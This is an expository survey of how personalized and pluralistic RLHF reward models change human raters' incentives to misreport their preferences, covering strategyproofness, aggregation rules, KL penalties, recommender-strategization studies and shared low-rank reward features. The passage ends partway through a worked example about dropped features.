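# How personalized and pluralistic reward models change raters' incentives to misreport

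## How raters' comparisons become a reward model, and when a false report pays

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, especially chatbots, on people's judgments of their answers. The people who compare or score the answers are called raters. Companies hire some of them, and others are users of the system being trained. Developers use the raters' judgments to fit a reward model, a function that scores any answer by how much people are likely to like it. They then train the chatbot to give answers that score well. Usually a single reward model represents everyone. Personalized and pluralistic methods fit several, one for each rater or group, because people disagree about what a good answer is.

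When raters disagree, some of them have a reason to lie. A rater who expects the majority to prevail can exaggerate their own preferences, or rank an answer lower than they really would because others like it too much. This reason would seem to disappear if each rater had a fully separate reward model, because a false report would only make the rater's own model fit them worse. Personalized systems are seldom that separate. They tend to learn some parts from everyone, or to merge the personal models into one system at the end, so a false report may still benefit the rater.

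### From comparisons to a policy

Training starts from a language model that can already hold a conversation. A rater sees a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of such choices. Asked who the South African president is, one model replied "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and suggested checking a recent source. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer. Developers collect these choices because comparing two answers is much easier than writing an ideal one.

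The Bradley–Terry model turns the choices into numbers. It supposes that every answer has a hidden reward, r, and that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the gap. When the gap is zero, the rater is equally likely to pick either answer. The chance of picking A is 73 percent at a gap of 1 and 95 percent at a gap of 3.

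Developers fit a reward model by finding the rewards that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In practice they minimize the sum, over all comparisons, of log(1 + exp(−(r(winner) − r(loser)))). Each choice pulls on the gap between the two rewards with a strength equal to the probability the model had given to the opposite choice. If the model already gives A a 95 percent chance of winning, one more vote for A hardly changes the gap, while a vote for B pulls nineteen times as hard, whether or not it is honest.

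The formula uses only the gaps between rewards, so adding ten points to every reward changes nothing, and Liu and colleagues stress that comparisons can reveal only differences. Raters show how strong a preference is by how consistently they choose the same way, so they can exaggerate even when nobody asks them for a score. Someone who likes A slightly better might pick it 70 percent of the time across many similar pairs, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.85. If the same person picked it 95 percent of the time, the gap would appear to be about 2.9.

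A useful reward model has to score answers that no rater has seen. It is usually a language model with a new last layer. The earlier layers turn a prompt and an answer into a list of numbers called features (4,096 of them in LLaMA 7B), and the last layer computes the reward as a weighted sum of these features. Much of the theory takes the features as given and treats a rater's preferences as a list of weights.

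People interact with the policy, the trained system's rule for choosing answers, which may be random. Developers adjust it to raise the expected reward minus a penalty for departing from the original model. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the ideal solution, in which the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times exp(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β sets how strongly training favors higher rewards. Suppose two answers were equally likely at first and their rewards differ by half a point. If the system chooses between them, it picks the better one 62 percent of the time at β = 1 and more than 99 percent of the time at β = 10. A rater who can slightly change a reward may therefore greatly change how often each answer appears.

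### Misreports and the people who make them

A misreport is false feedback, or a false statement about oneself, that a rater gives to change the outcome, so careless errors do not count. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists inattentive raters alongside strategic and ideologically motivated ones. All three can spoil the data, but changing the training method can remove a strategic rater's reason to lie, while it will not make an inattentive rater more careful.

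*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives the most useful formal treatment. Each rater has a true list of weights. An honest rater's choices are drawn at random from the Bradley–Terry formula with those weights, while a strategic rater's choices are drawn from the same formula with different weights. The definition excludes a rater who reviews their honest draws and flips the unlucky ones, because including them would confuse manipulation with correcting noise.

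A training method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. A rater gains if misreporting raises the expected value of the final policy under their true reward function. Exact strategyproofness is a demanding standard for a method that learns from noisy choices, so Kleine Buening and colleagues also define ε-strategyproofness, under which a rater can gain at most ε by misreporting. A method with a small ε is approximately strategyproof.

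An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, describe a related measure called regret, which is the most a participant could gain by lying while everyone else's reports stay fixed. Researchers who train neural networks to run auctions estimate regret by searching by computer for profitable lies. An and Du warn that a weak search misses the best lies, so a mechanism can seem to deter lying in training but fail under a stronger attack. An experiment that tries a few misreports on a reward model and finds no benefit to the rater may likewise have missed the best ones.

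Researchers differ on what a strategic rater wants. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that raters want the final policy to give answers they like, and care about the reward model only as a means to that. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, assume that raters care about how far the pooled opinion is from their own, and also about costs. Because raters care about costs, a payment rule that charges or rewards them based on the reports can make truthful reporting their best choice.

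Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, study a different kind of rater, a worker who reports repeatedly and wants lasting influence or pay. These workers judge matters of fact, such as whether a road is congested, and the platform later learns the truth and adjusts each worker's weight according to their accuracy. This is a good remedy for that setting, but it does not carry over to raters who simply want different answers, because the platform cannot later learn that someone's preference was wrong.

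Under a strategyproof method, truth is a rater's best report whatever the others report, so strategyproofness requires no assumption about what raters know. To gain by misreporting under any other method, a rater needs some idea of what the others will say and how the method will combine the reports. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) accept that ignorance of either may weaken the incentive to manipulate, but they would not rely on it, just as one can't rely on obscurity to keep a computer secure. Raters can also guess well with little information, since people who hold an unpopular view usually know that it is unpopular.

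### An average, a median and a pooled reward model

Conitzer and colleagues show why a rater might misreport, using an example in which three raters score an answer from 0 to 10. Two give it a 6, and the third thinks it deserves a 3. If the system takes the average, honest reports produce a score of 5. The third rater can lower the average to 4, which is closer to 3, by reporting 0. If the system takes the median, the score is 6 either way. The median is strategyproof here, provided that a rater's only goal is to bring the median closer to their own true rating.

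That proviso matters a lot for chatbots, because people receive an answer, and its score matters only in comparison with the scores of other answers. Suppose the system gives whichever of two answers has the higher median score. Two raters give A a 3 and a 9, and both give B an 8. The third rater honestly scores A at 7 and B at 6. The medians are then 7 for A and 8 for B, so B wins. If the third rater instead gives A a 10, A's median rises to 9, and A wins, as that rater prefers.

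*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general test. When everyone else's reports are fixed, the outcomes a rater could still bring about form a menu, and the rater's own report cannot add to it. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, for raters whose preferences are lists of weights, a method is strategyproof exactly when it always gives each honest rater their favorite item from such a menu.

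In the example with one answer and two scores of 6, the third rater can move the average anywhere from 4 to about 7.3. The rater's favorite result on that menu is 4, but an honest report of 3 gives 5, so averaging fails the test. With the median, the only result on the menu is 6. If the other two scores were 2 and 8, the median's menu would run from 2 to 8, and an honest report of 3 would give 3.

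Ordinary RLHF can also reward misreporting. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a single reward model trained on everyone's pooled comparisons ranks answers as a Borda count would, by how often each answer beats the others on average. Under a Borda count, a rater can help a favorite by marking down its closest rival. Suppose two raters order four answers B, A, C, D, a third orders them A, B, C, D, and each rater compares every pair once. If all three report truthfully, B wins eight comparisons and A wins seven. If the third rater gives two false labels, picking C and D over B, then B drops to six wins and A comes first.

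Closing such loopholes can reduce welfare when everybody shares one policy. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, any strategyproof method can, in the worst case, achieve no more than 1/k of the average welfare that the best policy would give. The proof uses a classic voting theorem that a strategyproof rule must in effect either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. Conitzer and colleagues point out that people can avoid the conflict by splitting up, as when a dinner party cannot agree on a restaurant and each group goes to its favorite. A personal reward model takes this idea to its limit, since it is meant to describe only one rater.

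### The designs

The simplest design fits a separate model to each rater, using only that rater's comparisons. Park and colleagues treat this as the naive version of personalization. Its weakness is a shortage of data, because a few dozen comparisons do little to determine thousands of weights. Halpern and colleagues call a separate model for each user infeasible when each user supplies so little data.

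Most personalized methods therefore split the model into shared components, learned from all raters' data, and a few personal parameters, learned from one rater's data alone. In low-rank reward modeling, which Freedman (2026) builds on in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, the shared part is a small set of basic reward functions. Each rater's reward is a weighted mix of these, and only the weights are personal. Once the basic functions are in place, a new rater needs very few comparisons; Freedman cites earlier work in which ten were enough. So few are needed because other people's choices determine what any one person's model can express.

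A coarser method fits one reward model for each cluster of raters. In Park and colleagues' version, training learns a chosen number of reward models and assigns each rater to the one that best predicts their choices, so raters don't state which cluster they belong to. The company then needs to run only one chatbot per cluster.

Sometimes a single decision has to hold for everyone, as when an AI system moderates an online community. Developers can still learn personal rewards, but they need an aggregation step, a rule that combines them into one joint policy. In Freedman's system, a language model proposes several answers, a jury of personal reward models ranks them, and an instant-runoff vote picks the winner. Other aggregation steps maximize average welfare or follow a maximin rule, which chooses the policy whose worst-off rater or group does best. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that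 existing methods of both these types are open to manipulation. Because each personal model acts as a vote on the joint policy, a person may have good reason to misreport their preferences.

A system can also serve a divided public by varying its answers. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, use the term distributional pluralism for systems that give each answer as often as people in a given population would. In their invented example about car-free streets in a city, half of the people want many more of them, 30 percent want more with exemptions, and 20 percent want no change. The system would give the three answers in those proportions. This resembles random dictatorship, a rule that picks one rater at random and follows that rater's preference.

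The last design relies on what people declare about themselves. Wu and Bodhwani call a model steerable if it responds faithfully to a stated perspective, group, role or value. Conitzer and colleagues sketch how to train for something similar, with a reward model that takes a description of the rater and predicts how a person of that description would score an answer. A rater can then misreport by giving a false description, even if all their comparisons are honest. Hao and Duan cite findings that many workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, lied about such things as their demographics in screening questions to get better-paid tasks.

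Real systems combine these designs. Freedman's system has shared components and a joint policy, and Halpern and colleagues note that developers who have fitted several reward models can use them in different ways, such as matching each user to one of them or drawing from them at random. Whether a rater gains by misreporting therefore depends on both how the reward model was learned and how the system uses it afterward.

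### Four routes from a report to an outcome

Depending on the design, personal or group rewards may remove the gain from misreporting, or only move it to a part of the system that raters still share. A false report can have effects through four routes: the rater's own parameters, the shared components, the joint policy, and what other people are served.

The tailor comparison describes how a report affects the rater through their own parameters. A person who likes answers of moderate length but always picks the shorter one will get curt answers. If a report affects only the rater's own parameters, and the system then gives them the best answers according to that report, an honest report gets them the answers they like most of those available. This argument assumes that the rater will use the system. A hired rater who never will loses nothing by reporting someone else's preferences.

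Shared components can give even a rater who cares only about their own answers a reason to misreport. By shifting the common features, a false report may lead to a personal model that no honest report would have produced. Whether that model can serve the rater better depends on how much one person's data move the shared components. With a joint policy, the original motive to misreport returns almost unchanged, because the rater's personal model is one input to the aggregation step and an exaggerated model may count for more.

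Whether a rater gains by changing other people's answers depends on the rater's motives as well as the system's design. In ordinary RLHF everyone gets the same policy, so a rater who wants good answers for themselves and a rater who wants to influence the public are both trying to change that policy. If each person has a fully separate model, the first rater gains nothing from changing anyone else's model, and the second has no way to do so. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe raters like the second, who misreport to reinforce narratives that favor their own views. Such a rater would gladly accept a badly fitting model of their own if the same false comparisons also changed a feature, a cluster or a vote that other people's answers depend on.

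## A separate reward model for each rater

Suppose a developer fits each rater's reward model from that rater's comparisons alone, and then gives each rater a chatbot trained on their own model. Lying to such a system seems as pointless as giving a tailor false measurements. The argument rests on five assumptions:

- The rater's reward model depends on no one else's data.
- The chatbot trained on that model is the one that answers the rater.
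- The rater cares only about the answers they receive themselves.
- Training recovers whatever preferences the rater reports, and the chatbot gives the answers that the recovered model scores highest.
- The developer makes no other use of the report, now or later.

### Why honesty would be best

Let r be the rater's true reward function, and let s be the one that their reports imply. Write V(π, r) for the average reward, judged by r, that the rater gets from a policy π. If the rater reports s, the system adopts the policy π_s that maximizes V(π, s). If the rater is honest, it adopts π_r, which maximizes V(π, r) over all the policies the system can run. Since π_s is one of those policies,

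V(π_s, r) ≤ V(π_r, r)

A rater can't do better by misreporting than by reporting honestly. Other raters' reports don't appear in the inequality, so this holds whatever they report, and the method is strategyproof. In the terms of Wojtowicz and colleagues, each rater's menu contains every policy the system can run, and a rater who reports honestly gets their favorite.

However, other reports can serve a rater just as well as an honest one. Doubling every reward leaves the same answers ranked highest, so a rater who exaggerates every reward by the same factor neither gains nor loses. Under this argument, a rater has no motive to lie, but also no reason to avoid harmless lies.

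Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023), in *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems*, describe the same independence in an idealized recommender system that knows every user's tastes perfectly. The best recommendation for one user then does not depend on other users. They consider perfect knowledge untenable in practice and use the idealized system only as a starting point.

Park and colleagues design both personalized and pooled systems, but they do not prove that the personalized ones reward honesty either. They analyze strategic raters, and derive a payment rule, only for the case where everyone's opinions are merged into one. For the personal models, they assume that each rater's comparisons are honest draws from that rater's true reward function.

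Even a system that keeps every rater's data separate can break the other four assumptions.

### Raters the chatbot never answers

Hired raters who will never use the finished system don't benefit from one report more than another, so they may choose whatever answer takes the least effort over the honest one. If the company later uses a hired rater's model for customers who seem to have similar tastes, the rater is deciding what strangers will read without being affected by the result.

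Some raters would value that power. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) notes that people who try to steer a platform are not always purely self-interested.

### A chatbot held close to its starting point

The penalty for departing from the original model keeps a chatbot from giving the top-scoring answer every time. If two answers were equally likely at first and the penalty has weight λ (the inverse of β in the earlier formula), then

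P(better answer) = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap/λ))

where the gap is the reported difference in reward. Take a true gap of 1 and λ = 1. An honest rater gets the better answer 73 percent of the time. A rater who reports a gap of 3 gets it 95 percent of the time, which raises their average reward by 0.22.

To report the larger gap, the rater only has to pick the better answer in 95 percent of comparisons instead of 73 percent. At λ = 1 the chatbot gives each answer as often as the rater chose it, so a rater who wants the better answer every time should choose it every time. Such a rater exaggerates how much better the answer is but still ranks the answers truthfully. Tripling every gap has the same effect on the policy as dividing λ by three, however many answers there are, so raters who exaggerate in effect set their own penalty weight.

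With two equally likely answers, a rater can gain at most about 0.28λ by misreporting. The gain peaks when the true gap between how much the rater values each answer is about 1.3λ. It is lower for smaller gaps because the rater cares little which answer they get, and for larger gaps because honest reporting already usually gets them the answer they prefer.

A rater with unusual tastes can gain much more by exaggerating. Suppose the original model gives the rater's favorite answer 1 percent of the time, with the true gap and λ still at 1. An honest report raises that to 2.7 percent, while a reported gap of 10 raises it to more than 99 percent. The people whom a standard chatbot serves worst therefore have the strongest reason to exaggerate.

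The gain disappears as the penalty shrinks. When λ = 0.1 and the true gap is 1, an honest rater already receives the better of two equally likely answers more than 99.9 percent of the time.

It also disappears if the rater wants the penalty. Developers include the penalty partly because a reward model can be badly wrong about answers unlike any in its training data, and a rater may reasonably share that worry. The usual penalty is λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new probabilities are from the old ones. If the rater's own satisfaction includes the same penalty, and the worse answer's reward is counted as zero, then in the first example the rater's satisfaction is 0.62 after an honest report and only 0.45 after reporting a gap of 3. The rater and the system are then maximizing the same thing, so the inequality holds again.

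A developer could instead rescale the personal models so that their rewards all have the same spread. Exaggerating every gap between responses by the same factor would then have no effect, though a rater could still exaggerate some gaps more than others.

Scarce data can give raters a reason to exaggerate even when the chatbot always gives the top-scoring answer. Suppose a rater would honestly pick A over B in 60 percent of comparisons, and their reward model is trained on five of them. A wins the majority only 68 percent of the time, so almost a third of such raters end up with the answer they like less. A rater who always picks A avoids this risk. With 101 comparisons, the honest rater's chance of getting A rises to about 98 percent, so exaggerating gains them little. By Kleine Buening and colleagues' definition, the rater who always picks A is misreporting, since they choose as if they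 had different weights, but their reward model is more likely than an honest rater's to score their preferred answer higher.

### Models that learn the wrong lesson

A model can also fit an honest rater's data correctly but generalize wrongly from it, and so serve that rater badly. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) gives the example of a video service that sorts its films into horror and comedy, and assumes that every user clicks only on horror, only on comedy, or on both. One user likes many of the horror films and a few atypical films that the service has filed under comedy. After a single click on one of these atypical films, the service rules out the horror-only type, concludes that the user likes everything, and shows an even mix.

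Suppose this user likes 60 percent of the films filed under horror and 5 percent of those filed under comedy. With the even mix, they like about a third of what they see. If they ignore the few comedies they enjoy, the service settles on the horror-only type, and that share rises to about 60 percent. The service also gains, because it earns money from clicks.

Cen and colleagues prove that in this setting the service never earns less from a strategic user than from a naive one, and that honest clicking is best for the user only if everything the user likes falls into one of the service's two categories. For the second result, they assume that the user likes a larger share of one category than of the other and that the service rarely recommends films at random.

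A personal reward model can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the model scores answers only by length, and the rater wants long answers about recipes and short answers about everything else. Recipes make up 60 percent of the comparisons but only 20 percent of the rater's later questions. If the rater compares honestly, the model will reward longer answers, and the chatbot will get the length right on 20 percent of those questions. If the rater also picks the shorter recipe answers, the model will reward shorter answers, and the chatbot will get the length right on 80 percent. Fitting finds the rewards that best predict the rater's choices, but when no available model matches the rater, those rewards may not lead to the best answers.

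If the model also took the topic into account, honesty would again be the rater's best choice. But if the developer later fits such a model to the old comparisons, it will learn from the rater's lie that this rater wants short recipes. The lie that helped the rater under the old model then hurts them under the new one, and the assumption that a report has no later use fails.

Cen and colleagues prove related results for the video service. When users are strategic, clicks collected under one algorithm do not reliably predict what will happen under another, such as one that shows less toxic content. Giving the service a richer set of user types can even lower its earnings. They recommend "trustworthy" algorithms, which give users no reason to strategize and guarantee them a minimum payoff. A service can move toward this by offering users a choice of algorithms and by letting them give feedback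 on the algorithm itself. They think waiting longer before using new data would probably not help, because users think about how a platform will use their behavior, not when.

The video service wants clicks, whether or not users enjoy what they click on, but users can have reason to misreport even when a platform's interests match theirs. *Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) shows this in a model where a user first watches a varied batch of videos, and the platform, which shares the user's interests completely, then recommends one kind of video based on what they watched. If the platform treats that viewing as honest and users care enough about the future, honest viewing is generally not an equilibrium, so some users can do better by distorting what they watch.

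In Haupt and colleagues' main example, a platform has majority videos, minority videos, and mainstream videos that both groups like. It treats anyone who watches a mainstream video and no minority ones as a member of the majority, and shows them majority videos from then on. Minority viewers dislike majority videos, so when future recommendations matter twice as much as the first batch, they skip mainstream videos altogether, even though they like them as much as minority videos. Haupt and colleagues point out that the platform could show mainstream videos to everyone, which would be almost as good for viewers in this example and would give nobody a reason to pretend.

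This motive arises partly because the platform sorts people into groups it already knows. Minority viewers also make things worse for one another by distorting what they watch. Haupt and colleagues prove that with two types of user, each member of a group that distorts would do at least as well if the whole group watched honestly, because the distortions lead the platform to exaggerate what the group likes. A fully separate model for each rater would not use a group picture, but it would have less information when a rater has made only a few choices.

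They suggest three remedies. The platform can treat minorities as somewhat larger than they appear in the data, promise not to draw conclusions from videos that everyone likes, or choose a more informative first batch.

The chatbot may also maximize something other than what the rater wants. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) studies an algorithm that maximizes how long people stay engaged. Users decide deliberately whether to engage with an item, but impulse determines how long they stay. Suppose a tempting item holds a user for 20 minutes and a more rewarding one for 5. If the user always accepts both, the algorithm will keep offering the tempting one. It will switch only if the user turns down the tempting item more than three times in four, giving up some enjoyment each time.

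Shirali proves that only users who look far enough ahead find it worthwhile to steer the system through their feedback, and that a small costly signal, such as an extra click to show disinterest, greatly reduces how far ahead they need to look. One of Shirali's examples is a therapy chatbot that keeps people talking by affirming what they say, even if that delays their progress. A user who cuts short sessions they enjoy, so that the chatbot will challenge them more, is giving misleading feedback because honest feedback would serve them badly.

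### What listeners and viewers do

Boutilier and colleagues expect strategic behavior by users to be rare and limited, because few people will think through how a complicated system responds to them. They also don't call it strategic when a user who trusts the system to act in their interest picks a song they don't much like, hoping for more by the same artist. They consider that only planning ahead. The distinction hardly matters for a reward model, because the model receives a false preference either way.

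Surveys suggest that such planning is common. Haupt and colleagues asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk about their use of TikTok, and nearly 60 percent said that they actively curated their feeds. One respondent made sure to finish videos from the right categories, even uninteresting ones, and to skip videos from the wrong categories. Another reported liking videos that they did not like, just to see more of that type. That answer counts against Haupt and colleagues' suggestion that platforms can take explicit feedback, such as likes, at face value because people can give it without changing what they watch. Giving a false like takes almost no effort, and the same is true of giving a false comparison of two chatbot answers.

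Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested behavior directly with a music player they built. They recruited 750 people and analyzed data from 657, excluding those who had technical trouble, failed attention checks or behaved in very extreme ways. Each person listened to songs in two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart them. The player picked songs at random regardless of what the listener did, so any difference in behavior between groups had to come from what the researchers told them.

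The researchers told half of the participants that the player would learn their tastes and recommend music to them at the end. They told the other half that the study was about what people in general like, which put them in much the same position as hired raters. Before the second session, the researchers told a third of the participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another third that it would give more weight to listening time. They told the remaining third nothing about how it worked.

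Both kinds of information changed what people did. Participants who expected recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than those who didn't, skipped 3.0 more songs within five seconds, and made 6.9 more clicks on the player's other controls. Participants who heard that likes mattered gave 2.9 more likes and dislikes than those who had heard nothing, while those who heard that listening time mattered gave 3.0 fewer. The likes group averaged 11.7 likes and dislikes and the listening-time group averaged 6.4, but their average listening times did not differ significantly.

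Cen and colleagues argue that participants weren't simply doing what they thought the researchers wanted, because their behavior also changed in ways the instructions didn't suggest. For instance, people who expected recommendations used the player's other controls more, though nobody had mentioned those controls. The promise of recommendations also had a larger effect on frequent users of music services, who gave 4.7 more likes and dislikes, than on infrequent users, who gave 1.5 more. That fits a strategic explanation, since frequent users have more to gain from good recommendations.

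However, if people respond to information about the algorithm in order to get better recommendations, those who expect recommendations should respond more strongly. The researchers looked for this difference and did not find it. They suggest that people carried over a belief from other services that likes matter most, whatever the instructions emphasized.

The experiment is good evidence that feedback depends on what people believe about the algorithm, but weaker evidence of lying, because a listener who presses "like" more often may be reporting real preferences more fully. Because the songs were random, the experiment could not show whether anyone got better music by changing their behavior.

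In the survey that followed, some participants did describe plain misreporting. One gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated, because they loved the band and wanted similar music. Others withheld likes from songs they enjoyed so that the same artist would not fill their feed. About 47 percent of participants described strategizing on the platforms they normally use, 28 percent did not, and 25 percent gave unclear answers. These shares are rough, since ChatGPT sorted the written answers in ten separate sessions and the 47 percent figure has a standard deviation of 19 points. The question also gave examples of strategizing, which may have prompted some people to agree.

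Later work has added more self-reports than experiments. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) builds on the music experiment with a survey that compares what people say about their own strategizing with the answers of their "digital twins", AI models meant to respond as each person would. The survey tests the twins and does not replicate the music experiment's behavioral result. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) reviews studies in which people steer their feeds according to folk theories of how the algorithm works, and notes that little research has compared these theories with how platforms actually use feedback. Someone with a wrong theory may misreport and get worse recommendations as a result.

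### Chatbots that remember

On a music or video service, people know that today's click may shape next month's feed. Some participants in the music experiment used private browsing for this reason, or kept several accounts for different moods. A chatbot with memory creates a similar concern because it stores notes about the user. These notes are not a reward model, but they also let what a person says today affect the answers that person gets later.

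Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *What should AI forget?*, collected 179 incidents from 146 people who had told a chatbot something and later wanted it forgotten. They recruited only people with such an experience, so the study cannot show how common it is. They found that the remedies are awkward. A temporary chat keeps a conversation out of memory, but only if the user chooses it before starting. Someone who wants the chatbot to remember most things but not a particular one has to withhold it or delete the stored note afterward.

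Most of this concerns privacy, and a person who withholds a fact to keep it private is not trying to get better answers. But the two motives can overlap. One participant in *Customizing Emotional Support* (2025), a study of people who built their own supportive chatbots, wanted to block certain memories temporarily, because people's reactions to reminders of the past change with their emotional state. The participant wanted to control how the chatbot responded by controlling what information it had. Without a way to block memories, the obvious substitute is to leave things out or say something untrue.

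People also have a reason to be open, since withholding information can make a personalized system serve them less well. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026) found that students removed details that were very sensitive or irrelevant to their task, but only two turned memory off in the session that offered the option. One of the others thought that turning it off would significantly affect how well the chatbot could complete the task.

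Deliberate misreporting is also harder when people cannot tell which of their remarks the system will use. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) found that ChatGPT had initiated 96 percent of the memories in its sample without a detectable command from the user. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports a similar share, 95 percent of 7,051 memory updates. A music listener who presses "like" knows they are sending a signal, but a chatbot user may learn only later that a passing remark was used as one. This uncertainty could also lead cautious people to withhold more than they need to. None of these studies compared what people told a chatbot with what they really preferred, so they are evidence of withholding, not of false feedback.

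## Features and averages learned from all raters

Personal reward models share components because most raters give too little data to train a separate model for each. In *LoRe*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) fitted personal reward models to the PRISM dataset, where raters in the training set supplied fewer than four examples each on average.

Pooling everyone's comparisons would solve the shortage but lose the differences between people. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of one user who prefers a formal answer and another who prefers a casual one. A pooled model scores the two answers about equally, which suits neither user.

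Shared components are a compromise, but a false report can change them for everyone.

### Shared features and personal weights

The usual form of a personal reward is

r_i(answer) = θ_i · ψ(answer)

Here ψ condenses an answer's many raw features into k shared features, and θ_i contains rater i's k weights, one for each feature. Suppose the shared features were formality and length. A rater with weights of 2 and −1 would like formal, short answers, while one with weights of −1 and 1 would like casual, long ones. In practice the features have no names, and training learns them together with the weights.

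Park and colleagues' algorithm searches for the single ψ and the personal weights that make all the recorded choices most probable. Then, for each rater, it considers every reward function that stays close to the fitted one on the recorded comparisons. It chooses the policy that does best, relative to a reference policy, in the worst case among these functions. For a person who arrives later, a shorter algorithm keeps ψ fixed and fits only that person's k weights.

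Sharing features greatly reduces the data needed. With N raters and d raw features, separate models have N × d parameters to learn. If ψ is linear, a model with k shared features has only d × k parameters for the features and N × k for the personal weights. For 1,000 raters, 4,096 raw features and 8 shared features, the total falls from about 4.1 million to about 41,000.

Park and colleagues prove that the remaining error has two main parts. The error in the shared features shrinks as the total number of comparisons grows, whoever makes them, but the error in a rater's own weights shrinks only as that rater makes more comparisons. With n comparisons per rater, no method can make the worst-case loss fall faster than the square root of k/n.

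The proof assumes that raters are diverse, meaning their weights spread out over all k dimensions. Park and colleagues express this using singular values, which measure the strength of each independent pattern in a table of numbers. For the table of all raters' weights, the square of the kth singular value must be at least a constant times N/k, where N is the number of raters. Each pattern of taste must therefore grow stronger as the pool of raters grows. A taste that only four people share fails this test once the pool is large enough. The guarantee is weakest for people with rare tastes, who also have the most to gain from making their taste look more common than it is.

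### LoRe and its successors

LoRe, the low-rank method that Freedman's system builds on, uses this form. It learns the basic reward functions on top of an existing reward model's frozen features and combines these functions for each rater using nonnegative weights that sum to one.

Bose and colleagues reported that LoRe predicted the choices of PRISM raters who were new to the system with 71 percent accuracy, compared with 61 percent for a single pooled model. These figures are unreliable. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) found an error in the released code. The code stored each preferred answer as plain text but each rejected answer as a Python list, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the preferred answer from the punctuation. When the researchers put both answers in the same format, accuracy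 fell from about 98 percent to about 59 percent, no better than the reward model LoRe starts from. Their correspondence with Bose and colleagues indicated that the error had also affected the published results.

Eldagla and colleagues then built a successor, in which a rater's weights are a population average plus a personal deviation:

w_i = w̄ + δ_i

A penalty on large deviations pulls the estimate for every rater toward the average. Weights can be negative, so the model can represent one rater liking what another dislikes. LoRe's blends need an extra basic function to represent this.

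On Community Alignment, a dataset of comparisons from people in five countries, the new model predicted choices 3 percentage points better than the reward model it started from. The whole improvement came from the average. Setting every personal deviation to zero changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a point, well within the noise. For people who were new to the system, deviations learned from five comparisons made predictions 1.2 points worse than the average alone, and even with fifty comparisons they were no better than the average. The personal deviations didn't help on PRISM either. These results seem hard to reconcile with the earlier finding, which Freedman cites, that ten comparisons are enough to fit a new rater's weights.

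The method can find personal tastes when they are strong and distinct. In artificial data with conflicting preferences, a rater's own model predicted their choices 40 points better than another rater's model. When the researchers planted two groups with opposite tastes in PRISM's data, accuracy rose from 54 to 83 percent. The method could still have missed weaker preferences, or ones that the frozen features represent differently, so the researchers do not conclude that real raters all want the same thing.

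If the personal part of the reward model has no effect, whatever the reason, everyone in practice gets the population's reward model. A strategic rater who wants different answers then has to move the average, as in ordinary RLHF.

Other recent designs also combine a part learned from all raters with a part fitted to each one. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) learns a common starting point for everyone's weights, then adjusts it using each rater's few comparisons. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses an average plus a personal deviation for image generation, because this can give steadier estimates when each user supplies only a few pairs. It alternates between fitting each user's weights and updating the shared part of the model.

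### How a report reaches the features

During training, a comparison changes the rater's own weights and the shared features together. In the linear version,

change in a feature ∝ (1 − p) × (the rater's weight on that feature) × (difference between the two answers)

where p is the probability the model had given to the rater's choice. Raters therefore have most influence over the features they appear to care about. Someone who exaggerates a taste ends up with a larger weight on it, and each surprising choice they make then moves the feature further. LoRe limits this because a rater's weights have to add up to one. Its successor relies on the penalty.

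A rater's influence on the features can also depend on how many comparisons they submit. LoRe averages each rater's errors before summing across raters, so a person with 300 comparisons has no more influence than a person with three. Eldagla and colleagues pool all the comparisons, so a rater's influence grows with the number they submit, whether or not those comparisons are honest.

Raters who arrive after the developer has fixed the features cannot influence them. Their comparisons set only their own weights, so the argument for honesty under separate models applies to them, with the same exceptions. But if the features, which earlier raters shaped, leave out something a newcomer cares about, no choice of weights can make the newcomer's reward model account for it.

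A small example shows how a false report can keep a feature from being dropped. Thirteen raters score two kinds of answer, P and N. Nine give P a 1 and N a 0, and the other four do the reverse. In a table this simple, each answer's singular value, which measures the strength of its pattern, is the square root of the sum of its squared scores, so P's is √9 = 3 and N's is √4 = 2.

To avoid fitting noise, the system drops any pattern with a singular value below 2.5, including N. It then predicts that the four N-raters have no preference and breaks the tie by giving them the more popular answer, P.

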